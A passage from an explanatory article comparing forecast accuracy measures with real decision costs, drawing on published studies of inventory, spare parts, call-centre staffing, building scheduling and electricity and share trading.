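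The published costs are enough to work out why. When the price of a missing unit goes from 5 to 10, the CNN's cost rises by 2.98, so its shortages averaged 0.60 units a day. The same calculation gives 0.62 for the LSTM. Leftovers account for the rest of the cost, averaging 0.70 units a day for the CNN and 0.63 for the LSTM. The CNN therefore ordered about 0.1 units a day more than customers wanted, or 6 percent of sales, while the LSTM was almost exactly right on average. The CNN has the lower cost once a missing unit costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a leftover one.

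So the reversal at the top probably reflects a small upward bias more than better knowledge of demand. The ordering rule also suits neither model. At 10 to 1 the shop should order the 0.91 quantile, but the simulation orders the point forecast at every ratio, which leaves more than a third of demand unmet with either network. Nobody knows which network would cost less if each had its own margin. In any case, a shop that chose the LSTM for its accuracy would pay only 0.8 percent more at 5 to 1 and 1.9 percent more at 10 to 1.

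### Warehouses that carry errors forward

Most goods don't spoil overnight, so yesterday's ordering mistakes affect today's stock. Zhou, Arık and Wang (2023), in *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management*, simulated a warehouse that restocks every period to cover forecast demand until the next delivery arrives. They used 334 monthly industry series from the M3 forecasting competition, with a delivery time of six months, and about 90,000 daily sales series from the Ecuadorian grocery chain Favorita, with a delivery time of seven days.

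They graded each model on three costs: holding stock, running out of it, and ordering erratically, which disrupts suppliers. For each cost, they compared the model with a rule that repeats the last value and converted the difference to a number between 0 and 1. They then combined the three numbers into one score. Lower scores are better, and a model that matches the rule on all three costs scores 0.87. Squared error has different units in each data set.

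| Model (what it was trained to minimise) | M3: squared error | M3: inventory measure | Favorita: squared error | Favorita: inventory measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (squared error) | 13.8 | 1.23 | 0.88 | 1.17 |
| Theta | 14.0 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Exponential smoothing | 15.2 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Seasonal scaler (squared error) | 20.9 | 1.27 | 1.23 | 0.85 |
| Seasonal scaler (inventory measure) | 22.1 | 0.74 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
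| ARIMA | 25.8 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| LSTM (inventory measure) | 226.5 | 1.02 | 3.42 | 1.10 |

The LSTM trained on squared error had the lowest squared error on both data sets, but on the inventory measure it came second to last on M3 and last on Favorita. The seasonal scaler, which just multiplies the value from one season earlier by a single learned number, did best on the inventory measure for both data sets.

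This is weaker evidence against accuracy than it seems, because the inventory measure does not include prices. It counts a doubling of a trivial cost as heavily as a doubling of a very large one. Zhou and colleagues also calculated total costs with explicit prices, which lead to a different conclusion about the two models trained on squared error. The Favorita costs come from a subset of 10,000 series.

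| Price of a shortage against price of storage | M3: LSTM | M3: seasonal scaler | Favorita: LSTM | Favorita: seasonal scaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 39,128 | 43,483 | 152.0 | 197.2 |
| 1 to 1 | 5,435 | 5,372 | 20.3 | 21.2 |
| 1 to 10 | 20,269 | 15,302 | 64.6 | 33.0 |

The LSTM kept more stock than the scaler and ran out less often. It was clearly cheaper when shortages were expensive, but on Favorita it cost nearly twice as much when storage was expensive. A grocer who considers empty shelves worse than excess stock would be right to pick the LSTM, which had the best squared error.

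Zhou and colleagues then trained both models directly on total cost. On Favorita, this cut the LSTM's cost by 54 percent when storage was ten times as expensive as a shortage, and the scaler's by 46 percent when a shortage was ten times as expensive as storage. These savings are probably overstated, because the simulation added no safety stock, which left the models trained on squared error with no margin for unequal costs. A simple adjustment might have closed some of the gap. On M3, with equal prices for storage and shortages, training the LSTM on total cost raised its cost by about 10 percent.

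The simulation also shows which parts of a warehouse's cost an ordinary penalty can handle. With no safety stock, the stock on hand always equals

forecast total demand over the delivery time − actual total demand over that time,

where the warehouse made the forecast one delivery time earlier. Storage and shortage costs are therefore a pinball loss on the total, not on each period. If a forecast is 10 units too high on Monday and 10 too low on Tuesday, a warehouse with a week's delivery time hardly notices, although the absolute error is 10 on both days. An analyst who scores the totals can capture this.

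A penalty on individual forecast errors cannot capture the cost of erratic ordering, because that cost depends on how one forecast differs from the next. Each order equals the latest demand plus the change in the forecast total since the previous period, so a model that keeps revising its forecast up and down produces erratic orders. Another model with equally large errors might revise its forecast much less and produce steadier orders, but it would receive the same penalty.

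### The truck parts simulation

Spare parts are hard to stock because a dealer may sell none for weeks and then need three at once. *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues, 2026) simulated three years of truck breakdowns at four dealers. Parts failed at random, with a probability that depended on their age, how hard the truck was used, and the season. The study covered 48 scenarios that varied in fleet size, how long parts lasted and whether the fleet grew. Seven models were trained on the first two years and forecast the third. An inventory simulator then added up the costs of storage, ordering, rush orders, transport and letting customers down.

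| Model | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.59 | 0.43 | 750,000 |
| XGBoost | 0.60 | 0.43 | 820,000 |
| Support vector regression | 0.64 | 0.50 | 840,000 |
| SBA | 0.66 | 0.51 | 780,000 |
| Croston | 0.67 | 0.52 | 740,000 |
| ARIMA | 0.68 | 0.53 | 750,000 |
| TSB | 0.73 | 0.57 | 780,000 |

Croston's method, which forecasts separately how often a part sells and how many sell at a time, had the lowest cost but ranked fifth in accuracy. XGBoost had the same absolute error as the random forest but cost 9 percent more. Within single scenarios, the correlation between absolute error and cost averaged −0.16, so accuracy was practically no guide to cost.

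One likely reason is that Fukuhara and colleagues tuned every model to minimise absolute error. If a dealer needs a part on fewer than half of all days, the forecast with the lowest absolute error is zero every day, and a dealer who followed that forecast would never stock the part. This explanation is a guess, because the paper doesn't report how far each model over- or under-predicted. It also gives no unit costs, so the relative cost of the two kinds of error is unknown.

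The ranking might also change under a better stock policy. The simulator used the same settings for every part and calculated safety stock as if demand followed a bell curve, although spare-parts demand looks nothing like one. The random forest, which someone choosing by squared error would have picked, cost only about 1 percent more than Croston's method. The greater risk was choosing XGBoost, whose accuracy was almost identical.

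### A score for late and early stock

Martin, Spitzer and Kühl (2020), in *A New Metric for Lumpy and Intermittent Demand Forecasts*, designed a score for this kind of demand. Stock-keeping-oriented prediction error costs, or SPEC, treats the forecasts as deliveries into an imaginary warehouse and the demand as withdrawals from it. Let x_i and y_i be the forecast and demand in period i, and X_t and Y_t their running totals up to period t. Then

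SPEC = (1/n) Σ_t Σ_{i ≤ t} (t − i + 1) × max[0, α₁ × min(y_i, Y_i − X_t), α₂ × min(x_i, X_i − Y_t)].

The formula works as follows:

1. For each period t, compare total deliveries so far with total demand so far.
2. If demand is ahead, find which orders are still waiting and charge α₁ for each missing unit.
3. If deliveries are ahead, find which units are still on the shelf and charge α₂ for each.
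4. Multiply each charge by the number of periods the unit has been waiting, then average over all n periods.

Martin and colleagues recommend weights that add up to 1. They use 0.75 for shortages and 0.25 for storage, a ratio of 3 to 1.

Their example has 14 periods, with demand for 8 units in period 9. Model A forecasts all 8 units one period early. Model B forecasts 4 units, also one period early, and never forecasts the other 4.

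| Model | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | SPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (8 units, one period early) | 1.14 | 3.02 | 0.14 |
| B (4 units, one period early) | 0.86 | 2.39 | 2.00 |

Model A forecasts demand of 8 units one period early, so it is wrong by 8 in two periods. The usual measures count both errors and therefore rank A below model B, which leaves customers waiting. SPEC ranks A above B because it counts the cost of storing 8 units for one period against A, and the cost of a shortage that lasts to the end of the series against B. The order would change only if storage cost more than nine times as much as a shortage.

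Without the waiting factor in step 4, SPEC is exactly the pinball loss at level α₁, applied to running totals. The factor makes the charge grow more than in proportion to time, so a unit that is three periods late is charged 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 times as much as one that is one period late. That may be right for an impatient customer, but shelf rent normally grows in proportion to time, so a user with ordinary storage costs would do better to leave the factor out.

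Martin and colleagues compared SPEC with estimated costs for a car manufacturer's spare parts and found a correlation of 0.96, compared with −0.02 for mean absolute error. For supermarket sales the correlations were 0.91 and 0.20. They calculated the costs from typical storage and shortage figures rather than taking them from the companies' accounts, so some of SPEC's agreement with them may come from the method of calculation. The weak correlations for absolute error are more informative, and they agree with the truck parts simulation. SPEC also assumes that a missing part stays missing until a later forecast covers it, although a dealer may be able to order one by express delivery.

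### Staffing a call centre

Call centres, like hospitals, can't save idle staff hours for later. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (Bastianin, Galeotti and Manera, 2018) compares 14 models and 33 combinations of them for forecasting daily calls to an Italian energy company 1 to 28 days ahead. The company received about 31,000 calls a day. The penalty was asymmetric squared error with an asymmetry level of 0.42, 0.50 or 0.58. At 0.58, under-predicting is about 1.4 times as bad as over-predicting by the same amount.

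For one-day-ahead forecasts, the changes were modest. The model confidence set procedure kept four single models at 0.50, three of those four at 0.58, and only the Airline model, a classic seasonal method, at 0.42. Bastianin and colleagues also tried levels from 0.1 to 0.9, one horizon at a time, and found the ranking "surprisingly stable".

The exception came when they scored all 28 horizons together. A model called MEM scored 0.58, the best of the single models, although its one-day-ahead errors were larger than those of a rule that repeats the call volume from the same weekday a week earlier. The joint penalty is probably responsible. It adds up the errors across horizons before applying the asymmetry, so a model that is too low at every horizon is penalized far more than one that is too high at every horizon. For equal errors at all 28 horizons, the ratio between the two penalties is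 about 12 to 1, not 1.4 to 1. Analysts who combine horizons this way need to check the ratio for errors that all have the same sign.

Bastianin and colleagues then converted the forecasts into money. A standard queuing formula gives the number of agents needed to answer 80 percent of calls within 20 seconds. In their invented pay scheme, a manager earns a bonus of 10 euros for each day staffing is within 5 percent of that number. Being 5 to 10 percent short costs the manager 2.50 euros, and being 5 to 10 percent over costs 1.25. Larger errors cost more, up to 10 euros in either direction. The last column shows the most a risk-averse manager would pay, over 351 days, to replace the weekly rule with each model.

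| Model | Root mean squared error (weekly rule = 100) | Value to the manager (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 55.9 | 1,517 |
| SARMAX-GARCH | 56.9 | 1,687 |
| SARMAX | 57.1 | 1,414 |
| ARMAX-GARCH | 58.5 | 1,545 |
| Poisson | 76.4 | 912 |
| MEM | 123.7 | −933 |

The Airline model had the lowest squared error, but SARMAX-GARCH was worth 170 euros more, about 50 cents a day. GARCH models also estimate how uncertain each day is, which helped both models that included this estimate.

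Bastianin and colleagues designed the pay scheme to punish understaffing, but asymmetry probably doesn't explain the reversal. A manager loses 11.25 euros by going from 4 to 6 percent overstaffed, while the difference between 6 percent over and 6 percent under is only 1.25 euros. How often a model's forecasts land inside the band matters more. A model with many small errors and a few large ones can land there more often than a rival with lower squared error. Elsewhere the two rankings agree closely, and the model with the highest squared error is also the one a manager would pay to avoid.

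### Scheduling classes around the peak

In a competition run by the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society and Monash University in Australia, entrants forecast electricity demand at six buildings and output from six solar installations for every 15 minutes of a month, then used the forecasts to schedule classes and batteries. Abolghasemi and Bean (2022), in *How to predict and optimise with asymmetric error metrics*, later ran eight sets of forecasts through the same scheduling program. The bill was the price of the electricity plus 0.005 times the square of the month's highest load.

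| Forecast | Error averaged over all 12 series (scaled) | Mean absolute error of net load | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0 | 0 | 32,494 |
| LGBM2 | 0.88 | 59 | 34,216 |
| LGBM_Opt | 0.64 | 68 | 34,233 |
| Bean | 0.64 | 78 | 34,252 |
| EVERGi | 0.81 | 90 | 34,282 |
| Abolghasemi | 0.74 | 82 | 35,003 |
| SZU | 0.77 | 68 | 35,040 |
| Stratigakos | 0.85 | 94 | 35,101 |
| FRESNO | 1.00 | 102 | 35,464 |

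Net load is the buildings' demand minus the solar output, and the scheduling program uses only that. Among the six competition entries, SZU had the lowest error on net load but cost 2.3 percent more than Bean's entry, the cheapest. Abolghasemi and Bean added the two LGBM models afterwards, and LGBM2 then had both the lowest error on net load and the lowest cost. Bean's entry was the most accurate of the six on the competition's own measure, which weighted all buildings equally regardless of size. Whether the most accurate of the six entries was also the cheapest therefore depends on the accuracy measure.

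Even the ranking by cost is uncertain. The scheduling problem was so large that the program usually stopped before proving it had found the best schedule. For most forecasts, the gap between the cost of the schedule it found and the lowest cost it had not ruled out was 3 to 10 percent, while the most expensive forecast cost only 3.6 percent more than the cheapest. The published correlation between net-load error and cost is 0.90, but it falls to about 0.6 without the perfect forecast, which is far from the rest.

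Abolghasemi and Bean made deliberately distorted forecasts from the true values. Halving every value gave a mean absolute error of 279, almost three times that of the worst real forecast, but the resulting schedule cost 34,204, slightly less than the schedule from any real forecast. Raising every value by 40 percent also led to a cheaper schedule than any real forecast did, at 33,815. Halving the load leaves its peaks in the right places, so the program can still keep classes out of the busiest periods. A real forecast can have a small average error but miss the quarter-hour that sets the monthly peak charge.

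An asymmetric penalty on each error would help only a little. Under-predicting a peak is the expensive mistake, because the program then treats that period as available and fills it. But under-predicting by the same amount at three in the morning costs almost nothing, and the forecaster can't be sure beforehand which period will be the peak.

### Trading with a battery

A battery owner buys electricity in a cheap hour and sells it in an expensive one, so the profit depends on the gap between the two prices. Adding 50 euros to the forecast for every hour therefore raises the absolute error by up to 50 euros without changing any trades. This helps explain why, in the earlier battery case, a forecast with 53 percent lower error hardly raised earnings.

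Serafin and Weron (2024), in *Loss functions in regression models*, tested how the penalty used in training affects profit. They fitted simple regression models to German day-ahead prices with five different penalties, then traded a small battery once a day from 2021 to 2024, but only when the forecast price gap, after energy losses, exceeded a threshold. The penalties were squared error, absolute error, percentage error, pinball loss at levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and a new directional loss:

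|y − x| + max(0, −3xy).

Here x is the forecast gap and y is the actual gap. If they have the same sign, the penalty is the absolute error. If the signs differ, the trader would buy high and sell low, and the second term adds a large amount to the penalty. A forecast of −2 for an actual gap of 2 gives a penalty of 4 + 12 = 16, which equals the squared error.

The most profitable penalty depended on the year and on the battery's running cost. At 100 euros per cycle, the directional loss and pinball loss at low quantile levels gave the highest total profits in 2023 and 2024. Squared error gave the highest profit in 2022, when the energy crisis sharply raised prices. With no running cost, models that traded frequently made the most profit, including those trained on percentage error and on high quantiles, which were otherwise among the worst.

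Low quantiles succeeded because the penalties are asymmetric. Forecasting too large a gap triggers a trade that loses money, while forecasting too small a gap only misses a chance to profit. But the tested thresholds ran from 40 to 100 euros, and nearly all of them were below the 100 euros it costs to run a cycle. A trader with a good forecast of the average gap should trade only when it exceeds that cost. With a lower threshold, deliberately low forecasts help by blocking trades that the rule should have excluded. Serafin and Weron give no accuracy ranking for these models, so we can't tell from their study how often the most accurate one lost.

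Profit can be a poor measure of forecast quality. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) examines a popular trading strategy that uses forecast quantiles as price limits. The trader picks the cheapest and most expensive hours from the median forecast, then bids to buy in the cheap hour at or below a high quantile and offers to sell in the expensive hour at or above a low quantile. In the version the paper analyses, the trades go through only if market prices meet both limits.

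They prove that this strategy can reward a dishonest forecast. Suppose prices in the cheap and expensive hours are independent and normal, with means of 40 and 100 and a standard deviation of 20 each. With the 0.8 and 0.2 quantiles as limits, an honest forecaster buys at up to 56.8 and sells at 83.2 or more. The forecaster trades on 64 percent of days and earns an average of 47 euros a day, ignoring energy losses. A forecaster who reports a standard deviation of 40 instead sets looser limits, trades on 91 percent of days and earns an average of 58 euros a day. A study that ranked models by this profit would put the model with the exaggerated uncertainty first.

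The strategy also treats the two hours separately, although prices in different hours usually rise and fall together. If their correlation is 0.8, the standard deviation of the gap is 12.6, compared with 28.3 if they were independent. Hirsch and Ziel suggest optimising the battery against a joint forecast of the whole day's prices. They show that even then, good and mediocre models may earn almost the same profit, because forecasts that lead to the same choice of hours earn the same amount.

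### A trading loss that turned out to be squared error

Energy trading can also lead straight back to the most ordinary measure. In the HEFTCom2024 competition, entrants forecast the output of a British wind and solar portfolio and chose how much of it to sell a day ahead. If a trader sold x megawatt-hours at the day-ahead price P, and the portfolio produced y, the rules settled the difference at the imbalance price S, with an extra charge that grew with the size of the difference:

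revenue = xP + (y − x)(S − 0.07(y − x)).

It looks as though a shortfall and a surplus should cost different amounts, since P and S differ. To find the real penalty:

1. The revenue is a quadratic function of x, and it is highest at x* = y + (P − S)/0.14.
2. The revenue lost by selling x instead of x* is 0.07(x* − x)².
3. The trader's penalty is therefore squared error, and the best bid is the mean of x*, which is the mean output plus the mean price gap divided by 0.14.

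If the trader expects the day-ahead price to be 7 pounds above the imbalance price, she should sell 50 megawatt-hours more than she expects to produce. The price gap changes her bid but leaves the penalty symmetric, because the same imbalance price applies to a shortfall and a surplus. If her errors in forecasting output are unrelated to her errors in forecasting the gap, the expected loss is 0.07 times the mean squared error for output plus about 3.6 times the mean squared error for the gap, so she should choose each model by squared error. Someone who trained the output model on pinball loss at 0.8, assuming that energy markets have unequal costs, would have lost money.

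### Shares and the cost of trading

An investor faces a threshold much like the battery owner's. Suppose buying a share and selling it the next day costs 0.2 percent in fees, so the trade makes a profit only if the share rises by more than that. Two forecasters predict its daily return.

| Day | Actual return (%) | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.1 |
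| 3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.6 |

Forecaster A has a lower mean squared error than B, 0.085 against 0.36. But A never forecasts a gain above 0.2 percent, so a client who follows A never trades and earns nothing, while B's client trades on the first two days and makes 0.7 percent after fees. The client's loss from a wrong decision is the elementary score for the mean at a threshold of 0.2. An investor who starts each day without the share can therefore rank forecasters by their scores at that threshold, which is a single point on a Murphy diagram.

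That stops working once she holds shares for longer. If she already owns the share and expects to want it the day after tomorrow, she should sell only if tomorrow's forecast is below −0.2 percent, because selling and buying back would cost that much. The right threshold therefore depends on what she did yesterday. Forecasts that keep changing sign cost her fees, just as forecasts that keep changing level disrupt a warehouse's suppliers. To rank forecasts, she has to run her trading rule over the whole history, including fees, rather than score the forecasts alone.

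### Which reversals a better penalty could have fixed

The table compares the studies on one scale, the correlation between the ranking by squared error and the ranking by cost or the study's own money measure. The building study uses absolute error instead of squared error. All the correlations come from the published results.

| Case | Models | Rank correlation | Result of choosing the most accurate model |
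|---|---|---|---|
| Shop orders, 5 to 1 | 7 | 0.93 | 0.8 percent more expensive |
| Call centre | 13 | 0.92 | Worth 170 euros less over 351 days |
| Building schedules | 8 | 0.79 | Also the cheapest |
| Favorita, inventory measure | 7 | −0.09 | Last |
| Spare parts | 7 | −0.25 | About 1 percent more expensive |
| M3, inventory measure | 7 | −0.45 | Second to last |

Unequal costs of over- and under-prediction explain why the two networks swapped ranks in the shop study. They also explain much of the difference between the LSTM and the seasonal scaler once storage and shortages are assigned costs. The simulations in both studies used forecasts without a margin, so the first thing to try would be adding one based on past errors. Unequal costs also at least partly explain why low quantiles did well for the German battery.

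Penalizing each error separately doesn't work when the cost depends on how errors relate to one another. In a warehouse, an early delivery offsets a late one. A peak charge depends on one quarter of an hour in a month, and battery scheduling depends only on the order of the hours and the gap between them. The analyst can handle the warehouse case by scoring totals over the delivery time or using SPEC, but has to simulate the decision for the peak charge and the battery.

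Accuracy rankings were a good enough guide where the decision followed the forecast closely and the models differed widely. In the shop and the call centre, they placed the weak models near the bottom and misordered only models that were almost equally good. Spare parts were the clear exception, where a 1970s method with a mediocre error outperformed most of the others.

An analyst can find out which situation applies before collecting any forecasts by copying the experiment with the halved loads. The analyst runs the cost calculation on the true values, then on versions that are 10 percent too high, 10 percent too low and one period late. If the high and low versions cost different amounts, the penalty needs to be asymmetric. If the late version costs far more or far less than its average error would suggest, timing matters and the score has to include it.
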